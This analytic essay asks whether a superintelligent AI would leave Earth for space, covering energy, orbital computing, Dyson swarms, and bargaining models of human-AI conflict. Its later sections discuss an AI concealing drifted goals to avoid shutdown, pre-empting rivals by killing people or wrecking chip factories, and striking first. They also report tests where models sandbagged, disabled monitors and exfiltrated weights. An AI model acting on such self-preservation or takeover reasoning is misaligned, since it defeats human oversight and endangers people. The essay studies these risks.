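Earth catches very little of the Sun's light. Imagine a sphere centred on the Sun, with a radius equal to Earth's distance from it, *d*. All the Sun's light passes through this sphere, which has an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*², so its share is:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² = (6,371 km / 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

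Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, which fits Schmidhuber's claim, reported by TelecomTV, that it receives less than a billionth. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), Google's proposal for data centres in orbit, gives the Sun's output as 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth therefore receives about 175,000 terawatts (trillion watts).

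A solar panel also collects more energy in space, where it is above the clouds and almost always in sunlight. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that a panel in the right orbit can receive up to eight times as much energy a year as one on the ground at mid-latitudes. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a detailed cost analysis, estimates three to five times as much as at a good site on Earth.

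### Fifty-three doublings

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to International Energy Agency figures in Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*. If the power that machines use kept doubling from that level, it would take about 22 doublings to equal all the sunlight falling on Earth, which is about 3.2 million times as much. It would take about 31 more to equal the Sun's whole output, which is about 2.2 billion times the sunlight falling on Earth.

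| Doublings since 2025 (rounded) | Average power | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 gigawatts | All data centres in 2025 |
| 6 | 3.5 terawatts | All the electricity people generate |
| 15 | 1,800 terawatts | 1% of the sunlight falling on Earth |
| 22 | 175,000 terawatts | All the sunlight falling on Earth |
| 46 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ watts | 1% of the Sun's output |
| 53 | 3.9 × 10²⁶ watts | The Sun's whole output |

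Earth's sunlight could power about 40% of the doublings in the machines' power use, though it would be a negligible part of the final total. Ten doublings after the machines outgrew it, it would supply less than a thousandth of their power. An AI that had just begun to grow might therefore depend entirely on Earth's sunlight, even though it would gain very little from it once it ran on a large share of the Sun's output.

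The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, a rate of growth that doubles their use in a little over five years. At that pace, machines would need about 110 years to reach the limit of Earth's sunlight and another 160 to reach the Sun's whole output. If their power use doubled every year, they would need 22 years and then another 31.

In practice, solar power on Earth would fall short of demand sooner, because only about half of the sunlight reaches the ground and less than a third of the surface is land. Panels that covered all the land and converted a fifth of the light would reach their limit about five doublings earlier. Nuclear power could support further growth. The example shows how long Earth's energy could meet the machines' demand, but an AI might move most of its activity to space long before it had to.

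### Materials and factories

To grow, an AI would need energy, materials, and ways to cool its machines and move what they made. The places it could go differ at least as much in the last three as in energy.

| | Earth | Moon | Mercury | Asteroid belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight (kilowatts per square metre) | 1.4 above the air, about 0.2 on the ground on average | 1.4, with two-week nights | About 9 | About 0.2 |
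| Mass compared with Earth | 1 | 1/81 | 1/18 | About 1/2,500 |
| Energy for a kilogram to escape (megajoules) | 63 | 2.8 | 9 | Under 0.2 |
| Metals | Abundant, but most of the iron is in the core | Iron, aluminium and titanium, mostly bound up in rock | About 70% of the planet | Some bodies are mostly iron and nickel |
| Cooling | Air, water and radiation | Radiation, or heat passed into the ground | The same, but in fierce sunlight | Mainly radiation, in weak sunlight |
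| Existing industry | All of it | None | None | None |

Moravec imagined his machines in the asteroid belt, where leaving an asteroid takes very little energy. But sunlight there is only about a seventh as strong as it is near Earth, so a solar panel would receive about as much as an average patch of ground on Earth. The Moon is close and fairly easy to leave. Mercury has the strongest sunlight and plenty of metal, which makes it a better place to collect energy on a huge scale than Earth, the Moon or the asteroids.

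Schmidhuber's comparison of sunlight doesn't apply to matter, because Earth has slightly more mass than Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon combined. Much of Earth's material is directly under the biosphere, and people would be unlikely to survive large-scale extraction. Earth's strong gravity gives some protection, because an AI building in space could get metal from Mercury using a seventh of the energy it would need to get it from Earth.

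That protection would weaken as the AI's energy supply grew. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which the Sun gives off in about a week. An AI with most of the Sun's output could do this even if it wasted most of the energy, though it would still need a use for the rock.

### The cost of leaving Earth

Gravity weakens as an object rises, so the work of lifting a kilogram shrinks with height. Over the whole climb, it adds up to the work of lifting the kilogram by one Earth radius at full surface gravity:

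energy = *g* × *R* = 9.82 m/s² × 6,371,000 m ≈ 63 million joules

The minimum energy needed for one kilogram to escape Earth's gravity is about 17 kilowatt-hours, ignoring air resistance and the small boost from Earth's rotation. That much electricity would cost between $1 and $4 at the prices Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give for American data centres.

Reaching low orbit takes only a little over half as much energy as escaping Earth's gravity, but real launches cost roughly 600 to 6,000 times the price of the minimum energy. Forethought puts the current cost at about $1,500 per kilogram, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use $3,600 for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. Fuel accounts for very little of the cost. For Starship, the much larger rocket SpaceX is developing, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate a fuel cost of about $8 per kilogram.

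Launch costs could therefore fall a long way if each rocket flew many times. Forethought estimates that Starship would cost about $93 per kilogram if both stages flew 10 times, $51 if they flew 25 times and $19 if they flew 100 times. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues extrapolate from past prices, which fell by about 20% each time the total mass launched by SpaceX doubled. If that continued, the price would drop below $200 per kilogram by about 2035, after some 1,800 Starship launches. Starship is not yet fully reusable. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that SpaceX's launch tower caught a returning Starship in November 2026, but that its booster had exploded the day before.

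Once an AI had mines and factories on the Moon or Mercury, it could launch heavy materials from there and perhaps send only advanced chips from Earth. The cost of launching from Earth would mostly affect how soon it could build those first mines and factories.

### Computing in orbit by late 2026

By late 2026 companies had shown that AI chips can work in orbit, but only on a tiny scale. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in 2025. According to Forethought, China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 satellites operating by May 2026 and had run a language model on them.

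Google launched the first prototype satellite for its Suncatcher project on 1 October 2026. Later that month the satellite sent back a haiku. *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) calls it the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU (Google's own AI chip) in orbit. The satellite has four TPUs and generates up to one kilowatt, enough to run one of them for about 20 minutes at a time, according to The Ritz Herald's *Google Satellite Returns First AI Response From Orbit*. Google plans to test two linked satellites in 2027. *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* says the company hopes to launch larger satellites in early 2029, each with roughly the capacity of one data-centre rack.

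SpaceX has a much larger plan, a constellation called Starmind with up to one million data-centre satellites. The US Federal Communications Commission approved it on 25 November 2026, over objections from Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. Their concerns included the risk of collisions and of satellites failing to leave orbit safely. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expects launches to begin in the third quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The licence requires SpaceX to launch the first satellite by November 2033 and the last by November 2040.

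Each Starmind satellite would use 175 kilowatts on average, so a million of them would use 175 gigawatts, according to Live Trading News. That is about three times what all data centres used in 2025, but it amounts to fewer than two of the 53 doublings. If the satellites lasted five years, as Forethought assumes for orbital data centres, SpaceX would have to replace about 550 a day.

Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*) and plans to send a prototype data centre to lunar orbit in 2028 (Boyle, 2026, *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*). Factories on Earth would still make all these machines, so AI that moved some of its computing onto them would still depend on the planet.

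### Disputed costs

Even if these projects succeed, computing in orbit may be only slightly cheaper. Forethought estimates that running one gigawatt of AI hardware for five years would cost between $36.8 billion and $42.5 billion on Earth. In orbit it would cost $48.2 billion with launches at $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50, though the two lower figures also assume lighter equipment. Each total includes $25.6 billion for the computers. At $100 per kilogram, orbit would be about 5% cheaper than the cheapest option on Earth. A company might build its next data centre in space for that saving, but it would hardly abandon the ones it already had.

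Cooling is one of the main disputes. In the vacuum of space, electronics can lose heat only by radiating it. Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) quotes the engineer Ariel Ekblaw comparing servers in space to "little volcanoes". A TPU can produce more than 100,000 watts of heat per square metre, while a radiator sheds only about 300, according to Information Age's *Pings in space*. The Suncatcher prototype has to pause every 15 minutes to cool. At 300 watts per square metre, one Starmind satellite would need nearly 600 square metres of radiator.

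Forethought thinks designers can solve this fairly cheaply. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a panel at 60°C sheds about two-thirds more heat than one at 20°C. A perfect panel at 40°C, radiating from both sides and shaded from the Sun, would shed about 1,100 watts per square metre, so the same satellite would need only about 160 square metres. Forethought expects radiators to make up 2 to 5% of total costs, but nobody has yet flown radiators as light as the ones it assumes. Radiators based on 1990s designs would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt if launches cost $250 per kilogram.

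Repairs may be a bigger problem. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists human maintenance among the things that data centres on Earth rely on. Forethought assumes that about 9% of chips fail each year, and chips that fail in orbit stay broken, so only 62% would still work after five years (0.91^5). A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the analysis, *will we really put data centers in space*, thought it generous to assume that chips would fail no faster in space than on the ground. Experts who spoke to The Intercept (2026) doubted that data centres in space would be worth the expense even if engineers could make them work.

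These estimates are for human companies over roughly the next decade, and Forethought explicitly assumes that no transformative AI arrives. An AI with capable robots could repair its own satellites and might design much better ones. The same robots would also make building on Earth cheaper.

### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) is the main technical account of expansion on a much larger scale. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is likely to arise elsewhere. They use exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what people could plausibly build in the future. They assume that within the next few millennia people could automate any task and build machines that copy themselves.

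Armstrong and Sandberg propose turning Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Half of the planet's mass would be enough to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance with iron mirrors averaging half a millimetre thick. The process would feed itself:

1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. They use a tenth of the power to throw material into space, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes on processing the material or is lost.
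3. Factories take five years to turn half of that material into collectors and place them in orbit.
4. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the machines can launch material faster.

Mercury gets about 9 gigawatts of sunlight per square kilometre. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this becomes useful power and that a tenth of that, about 0.3 gigawatts, goes to launching material, which is enough to launch roughly 34 kilograms a second. In five years, the first square kilometre of collectors could launch enough material to build nearly 700 more. Because the new collectors would power further launches, they calculate that the machines would finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

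Heat makes that schedule very doubtful. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman criticises this part of the paper. A rough calculation shows how large the problem could be. Lifting all of Mercury's mass takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If that is a tenth of the energy used, the other nine-tenths is 1.6 × 10³¹ joules. If all of this became heat on the planet, Mercury's surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's to radiate it away over 31 years, even at a constant rate. With the surface kept at about 730°C, the work would take more than 100,000 years.

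Much less wasteful launchers, or factories in orbit, would shorten this greatly. The swarm might also need far less material. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that most of the mirror area could be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, 500 times thinner than the average they allow for. Launching only that film, without its supports, would cut the 100,000 years to a few centuries. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, which replicates their model and tries other strategies such as mining asteroids, argues that nobody is likely to dismantle Mercury. The 31 years is therefore a poor forecast, but machines that could build more machines from local materials would still not need much from Earth after the first shipment.

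A Dyson swarm could still seriously harm Earth by blocking sunlight. If it took 10% of the sunlight evenly in all directions, Earth would cool by roughly 7°C, before counting any changes in ice or clouds. A complete swarm would leave Earth dark. An AI could move all its machines off the planet and still take its light, so to leave Earth unaffected it would also have to leave a gap in the swarm. At Mercury's distance, a gap that let Earth see the whole Sun would take up about 14 millionths of the swarm. Earth receives only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, but the gap would have to be a much larger share of the swarm because that light comes from the Sun's entire face.

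### Using both

An AI that was better off in space could still use Earth, just as people with plenty of other land still clear the chimpanzees' forests. Yudkowsky and Soares, who make this comparison in *If Anyone Builds It*, add that the AI's expansion would begin on Earth. Even if it wanted only a few solar systems, the simplest way to reach them might be to use up Earth's resources first, which would kill people as a side effect.

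The reply holds when work on Earth produces at least as much as it uses and takes nothing that the AI could use better in space. Machines that copied themselves from local materials could come close to meeting these conditions, since mines on Earth and Mercury would use different rock and sunlight. The reply is weaker when both sites need the same scarce resource.

Suppose an AI has 100 robots, whose number grows by 30% a year in space and 10% a year on Earth. After 20 years, it would have about 19,000 if it sent them all to space, but only about 9,800 if it split them equally. An AI with few robots would therefore do better to concentrate them where they multiply faster. At first that would almost certainly be Earth, because of its existing industry. By the time robots multiplied faster in space, the AI might have so many that keeping a few on Earth would barely slow its growth.

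Attention could also be scarce, even for a superintelligence that could leave a copy of itself in charge of Earth, because some kinds of computing need very fast links between chips. When companies train a large model, for example, thousands of chips exchange results at every step. A signal takes more than a second to reach the Moon and between 4 and 12 minutes to reach Mercury, so an AI that had to run as one closely connected system would have reason to keep most of its hardware in one place. It could still use other places for work that didn't need constant contact, such as mining or separate calculations.

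Moving a factory off Earth would take at least 63 megajoules per kilogram, so an AI might build new ones in space and leave the old ones running. It would have little reason to ship ordinary iron into space while Mercury or the asteroids could supply it. But data centres on Earth could send their results to space by radio or laser using very little energy. The energy needed for transport would therefore protect Earth's metal much better than the land and electricity that computers use.

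Waste heat gives an AI the strongest physical reason to put most of its growth in space. Solar panels largely use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but nuclear power and power beamed from orbit add heat. If all the growth in the doubling example came from nuclear or beamed power, Earth would warm by about 1°C after 15 doublings and by at least 7°C after 18, even without climate feedbacks. An AI might then stop expanding on Earth, but it would not need to remove what it had built. Forethought thinks chips could run with coolant at perhaps 40 to 60°C, so an AI that considered only its own machines could let the planet become far too hot for people and crops before it had to stop expanding.

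## The time before AI could leave Earth

Before an AI could leave Earth, it would have to operate among people and depend on things they own. The last step of the argument is that the AI would do no serious damage during this time. But people could threaten its plans while it still needed their help, and each side might have good reasons to distrust the other.

### Power, chips and rockets

Svedic imagined superintelligent machines settling in deserts, ocean depths and deep space, where they would not get in our way. In a 2015 reply on World of Weird Things, *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?*, the blogger Greg Fish pointed out that an AI would need a lot of space and energy, and that people control both. If it didn't know how to ask for them, or saw no need to ask, it might take them by force. Fish thought such a machine would almost certainly never exist,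 and he sided with Yudkowsky only reluctantly. But he thought a superintelligence that didn't cooperate with people was more likely to come into conflict with them than to leave them alone.

The AI would depend on people for much more than electricity. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan. Rockets need launch sites, fuel plants and permission from governments. James Barrat, who wrote a book about the dangers of AI, told Vice (in an article reposted by cur.at) that an AI would want energy, elements and "even cash".

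If people cut off a data centre's electricity, it would probably stop within days, once its backup generators ran out of fuel. A shortage of new chips would take much longer to have a serious effect. At the failure rate Forethought assumes, 9% a year, half of an AI's chips would still work after a little over seven years. An AI with its own power stations could therefore survive for years without new chips, but it would lose computing capacity when it needed more.

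This dependence would protect people at first, because an AI that wrecked the economy would also cut off its own supplies. But to leave Earth for good, the AI would have to stop depending on people. Machines that could dig mines, build factories and make chips on the Moon without human help could presumably do the same on Earth. People would therefore lose this protection at about the same time as the AI became able to leave.

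### Shutdown and rival AIs

People could end an AI's plans by switching it off. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that its owners would have strong reasons to do this even if it had done nothing wrong. A company wants all of the work its AI can do, so it would gain by replacing an AI whose goals match its own by 40% with one whose goals match by 80%.

An AI that had become indifferent to people would give its owner an obvious reason to switch it off and replace it. It would not care about the work it was built to do, and any computing time it spent on its own projects would cost the owner money. The AI could protect itself by hiding the change and continuing to work, but then people would not know that its goals had changed until it no longer needed to hide them.

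Salib and Goldstein add that courts, police and possibly soldiers would help the company if its AI resisted. The AI might therefore see everyone as a threat, not only the company. The company would benefit from replacing the AI, while the rest of the world would share the risk that it fought back.

Nate Soares makes a similar point in IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. But the article also cites analysts at RAND, a research organisation, who concluded that an AI would need four distinct capabilities to threaten human extinction, and that the threat would develop slowly enough for people to respond. A slow build-up would also give the AI longer to prepare for that response.

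Staying in operation is useful for most final goals, and some current models have tried to do so in tests. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that systems with different goals would replace them. In different cases, the models made subtle mistakes on purpose, tried to disable the mechanisms monitoring them, or copied what they believed were their own parameters to outside servers. During tests in 2026, AI agents also got into the systems of real organisations, including Hugging Face, though this is hardly evidence of drift.

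People could also build another AI. In the Vice article, Yudkowsky predicts that humans would probably try to threaten or destroy a superintelligence that worried them, perhaps with other AIs. The superintelligence would see any competing AI as a threat, which would give it a motive to kill the people who might build one.

This motive could remain even when the AI no longer needed anything on Earth. People who had built one superintelligence could build a second, and the second might want the same asteroids as the first. An AI about to leave would therefore have a reason to make sure that nobody could build a rival after it had gone. It might not have to kill anyone to do this. Wrecking the few factories that make advanced chips could delay a rival by years, though it would also do great damage to the economy. An indifferent AI would choose whichever method took the least effort and worked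 most reliably, even if a different method would harm people less.

### Whether attempts at control would start the fight

Svedic thinks that people would cause the conflict by trying to control a superintelligence that would otherwise have ignored them. A game that Salib and Goldstein use to analyse the problem gives him some support. In it, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by humans include shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, while attacks by the AI include anything that stops people from pursuing their goals.

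| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

The result depends only on which payoffs are larger, not on the exact numbers. The AI and humans each score more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although both would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

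These numbers are based on the assumption that the AI would gain a lot by taking what people have, which anyone who expects it to leave would dispute. Suppose instead that the AI would get only 2,500 from attacking peaceful humans and 3,000 from peace, so it would prefer to leave peaceful humans alone. Humans would still score more by attacking, so the AI would expect them to attack. Against an attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back, so it would fight. In this version Svedic is right, because the AI and humans fight only because humans gain from controlling the AI.

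People are very unlikely to give up control, even though neither side would have a reason to attack if humans also preferred peace to control and each side trusted the other not to attack. Companies build AI systems to work for them, and they already retrain or replace the ones that don't. Svedic's claim is therefore a reason to expect conflict, even if he is right about who would start it. Leaving the AI alone would also be risky, because people could be wrong about what it wanted, and if it did want what they had, they would get nothing.

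### Why the two sides might not make a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer to fighting. Political scientists call this the bargaining model of war, and Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to humans and AIs of roughly human ability.

Let everything in dispute be worth 1, and let *p* be the chance that the AI would win a war. War would cost the AI *a* and humans *h*. By fighting, the AI can expect to get *p* − *a*, and humans can expect 1 − *p* − *h*. If they make a deal that gives the AI a share *x*, humans keep 1 − *x*. Both sides do better with the deal than with war whenever:

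*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *h*

The range of possible deals is as wide as the two sides' expected losses from war added together, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. In one of Goldstein's examples, each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute. That makes *a* and *h* 0.1 each, so any share for the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 would be better for both sides than fighting.

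The two sides may still fail to agree if they estimate *p* differently. If the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, it will want a share of at least 0.6. If humans think its chance is only 40%, they will offer at most 0.5, so no deal would satisfy both. With these costs, no deal is possible if the AI's estimate of its chance is more than 20 percentage points higher than the humans' estimate.

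Goldstein expects such gaps to be unusually large between humans and AIs. Benchmark scores are poor evidence of how an AI would do in a war, and humans and AIs have never fought one. AIs could fight over data and computer networks instead of territory, and germs that kill people might not harm a machine. Many people might also assume that an AI could never beat them. Someone certain of this would set *p* at zero and offer the AI no more than 0.1.

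Either side could also mislead the other about its strength. An AI might exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it to avoid alarming people before it was ready. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) concludes that when the sides have different information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. Goldstein suggests better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AIs. These would help only if people could measure the capabilities of a system that might be trying to mislead them.

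### When the AI is getting stronger

A deal can also fail even when both sides know exactly how strong they are, if one of them expects to become stronger later. In a simple example, two sides divide something worth 1 in each of three periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner gets everything in all three, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. The AI's chance of winning a war is 30% in the first period and 80% afterwards.

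If humans attack immediately, they can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 per period, or 1.8 in total. The AI can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per period, or 0.6 in total.

At best, peace lets humans keep everything in the first period, which gives them 1. In each of the last two periods, the AI could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it would not accept a deal that gave it less. That leaves humans with at most 0.3 in each of those periods.

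| | Humans | AI | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Best peace for humans | 1.6 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Humans therefore attack, although the two sides together would get 0.6 more from peace. The AI would accept a smaller share to avoid war. If it took only 0.5 in each later period, humans would get 2.0 in total and the AI 1.0, which is better than war for both. But the AI can't convince humans that it will settle for 0.5 when it could demand 0.7. If the AI foresees the attack, it may also try to strike first.

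Humans would instead do better to keep the peace if the AI's chance of winning rose to less than 70%, or if war cost each side more than 0.14 per period. A slower shift in power could also make peace better for humans. Suppose the AI's chance of winning went from 30% to 55% in the second period and to 80% only in the third. At the start of the second period, the AI could expect 2 × (0.55 − 0.1) = 0.9 from a war over what was left, so humans could keep 1.1 of the remaining 2. With the 1 from the first period, they would get 2.1 from peace, compared with 1.8 from war. Goldstein credits the political scientist James Fearon with the general point that rational parties may still be able to avoid war when power shifts gradually.

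Goldstein gives historical examples of attacks on a rising power. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growth. He thinks AI could gain power faster than any country has. New abilities can appear suddenly when developers train larger models, and recursive self-improvement could speed up AI's progress further. He therefore proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and banning recursive self-improvement. Such limits would make the time before departure safer, but if they lasted, the AI might never be able to leave.

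Human governments also find it hard to make binding agreements with one another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this difficulty creates a significant risk of war between states before one of them builds a superintelligence. So people could suffer a terrible war over AI before any AI had decided whether to leave Earth.

### A promise to leave

An AI that wanted to leave could try to prevent an attack by promising that, if people let it grow, it would move into space and leave them everything on Earth. That would be an excellent deal for humans in the three-period example, because they would get 3 in total. But an AI that planned to stay would also have reason to make this promise, and after the first period it would be strong enough to break it.

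People wouldn't need to be sure of the AI to accept. If they think the chance that it will leave is *q*, and that otherwise it will stay and take 0.7 per period, peace is worth this much to them:

1 + 2 × [*q* + 0.3 × (1 − *q*)] = 1.6 + 1.4*q*

This is more than the 1.8 they expect from war as long as *q* is above about 14%. So even a fairly doubtful promise could keep the peace if the AI would still make a deal after breaking it. If a broken promise would instead leave people with nothing in the later periods, they would need to think the AI at least 40% likely to keep it. People who thought a broken promise meant extinction might need a much higher probability, since they would lose their whole future, not just two periods of it.

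If an AI's goals drift, its promise to leave Earth alone is harder to believe, because a later version with different goals would have to keep it. An early version could be sincere and still have a successor that wanted Earth. A system that preserved its goals could make more reliable promises, particularly if it had adopted promise-keeping as a final goal, as Bostrom suggests an agent might. But such a system might also keep the goals its makers gave it, and might never lose interest in people.

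*A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to bargain with each other using credible commitments that humans can't make. The paper is about deals between AIs, though, and people might not be able to check a commitment that another AI could verify. They would then have to trust a second AI to check it for them.

Helping the AI to leave would also make it stronger. Goldstein describes disputes over things that give power to whoever holds them, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, where the high ground was a military advantage. He thinks an AI's right to improve itself and the human ability to switch it off are both like this. Factories in space would be another case, because an AI would need them to leave Earth, but once it had them, people on Earth could no longer cut off its power or its supply of chips. Moravec's voters accept this risk when they banish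 their most powerful machines.

Once the AI had gone, separation could make peace easier to keep. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies limit wars by using obvious boundaries that both recognise, such as a coastline. Drawing on this idea, Goldstein worries that humans and AIs would lack such boundaries, because AIs have no civilians and their data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. He suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica. The edge of the atmosphere would be at least as clear a boundary as a coastline, and either side would notice if the other crossed it with large machines. But this boundary could help only after the AI had moved its hardware out of our cities, so it wouldn't make the move safer.

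### When the AI is far stronger

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs whose power is broadly comparable to ours. He says bargaining models don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. In the formula for a deal, *p* approaches 1 and *a* approaches 0, so the smallest share the AI would accept approaches everything. The AI would no longer have to offer people anything to avoid a war. People could still do well if the AI didn't want what they had, but the bargaining model can't predict whether it would.

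The danger of a two-sided conflict is therefore greatest after an AI becomes strong enough to resist people and before it becomes too strong for them to hurt. The longer this period lasts, the greater the total risk. If the chance of serious conflict were 2% a year, it would be about 10% over five years and 33% over 20. An AI that improved very quickly would get through this period sooner, but the balance of power would also shift more abruptly, which makes humans more tempted to attack in the three-period example.

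### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein think the law could make peace more attractive to both sides. They first consider giving an AI the right not to be switched off, deleted or given new goals without good reason. Its owner could still make it work all the time. In their example, an AI that obeyed would get a payoff of 1,500 and humans would get 3,500, so both would do better than the 1,000 each gets from fighting.

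They reject this solution because it is fragile. It works only if humans exploit the AI, since if they were kind enough to leave it alone, an obedient AI would lose the chance to get 5,000 by attacking. A small change in the numbers can also make it fail. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. They would need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer this to leaving the AI alone, and the AI would need more than 1,000 to prefer it to fighting, so there wouldn't be enough for both. People would also be tempted to take the right away later, because everything it gave the AI would come at their expense, and the AI would know this.

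Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. An AI might provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing time to use as it likes. Both sides gain from such a trade, so neither has to be generous. Courts can enforce small contracts like this, but if one side broke a treaty against destroying each other, nobody would be left to enforce it. After many trades, both sides would have a lot to lose from a war.

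Property would also give the law a way to deter AIs, because an AI that owned computers and money would have something to lose from a fine, unlike one that expected its owner to delete it anyway. Salib and Goldstein therefore see these rights as the basis for legal duties, with penalties for fraud and violence. The rights would also give an AI that wanted to leave Earth a peaceful way to do so, since it could earn money and pay for its own rockets.

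One objection is that the AI could use its earnings to become powerful enough to take over. Salib and Goldstein think the incentives for peace are strong enough to make up for this risk, but the three-period example gives some reason for doubt. If trade made the AI's power grow faster, people would have more incentive to attack before it was too late. The gains from continued trade would have to outweigh that incentive.

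People might also run out of things to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that, because of comparative advantage, an AI that is better than us at everything may still gain by leaving some work to us. Suppose a repair takes a robot one hour and a person five. If the robot could earn $500 in that hour by building satellites, the AI would gain by paying the person less than $100 an hour to do the repair. This is a good argument while robots are scarce. But if the AI built so many that an hour of a robot's time was worth only $5, it would pay the person at most $1 an hour, which might not buy enough food. The AI would still gain from the trade, but so little that the prospect of losing that gain would hardly discourage an attack.

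Trade keeps the peace because both sides expect more of it, but an AI that planned to leave Earth on a set date would expect less each year. In Salib and Goldstein's original game, attacking peaceful humans gains the AI 2,000 more than leaving them alone. If trade with people were worth 500 a year to it, more than four years of future trade would be enough to deter an attack. An AI that meant to leave in three years would lose only 1,500 in trade by attacking, which is less than it would gain. Fines would not deter it much either, because it would soon be out of reach of the courts and might not care what happened to the property it left behind. An AI with no use for anything on Earth would have less to gain by attacking, but then its lack of interest would be protecting people, and its legal rights would add little.

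The rights would also be hard to introduce. A company that had spent billions on an AI would have to let it work partly for itself, while everyone would share the benefit of a lower risk of war. Companies would probably oppose this unless governments forced all of them to accept it at once. Governments would have to act while AIs were still weak enough for people to control, when the need for such rights would seem least urgent.

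## Reasons to spare Earth when using it would pay

Once an AI was too strong for people to hurt, it could use Earth and space at the same time. The fourth step of the argument then depends on whether it would have any reason to leave Earth alone. Nate Soares thinks an indifferent AI would have none. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that it could take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, and that it would burn the biosphere as long as doing so released more energy than it required.

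Soares recalled, without redoing the calculation, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That ratio is roughly right for an average patch of land. But the Sun takes only about a twenty-thousandth of a second to give off as much energy as all living things contain. An AI that used much of the Sun's output would therefore gain almost nothing from burning forests, and the dispute is about whether so small a gain would be reason enough to burn them.

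### The price of a habitable planet

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares should estimate how much an AI would gain by killing humans. He guessed that it would increase the AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He thought most of the gain would come from not having to slow down to keep Earth habitable, a delay he guessed would be "more like a month than a year".

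The resources an AI would permanently give up by sparing Earth are easier to estimate than the delay. Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Leaving a simple gap for that light in a Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance would sacrifice about 14 millionths of the Sun's output, unless collectors further out caught the light that missed Earth. Earth contains about 0.2% of the planets' total mass. These losses are small for an AI that stays in the Solar System and negligible for one that spreads to billions of other stars.

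Delay also becomes a permanent loss, because the universe is expanding. Nothing that leaves now can reach a galaxy more than about 16.5 billion light years away, and in today's distances that limit shrinks by one light year every year. The volume within reach is proportional to the cube of the distance *r*, so the share lost each year is about:

3 / *r* = 3 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

A month's delay therefore costs about 15 parts in a trillion, which is within Christiano's range.

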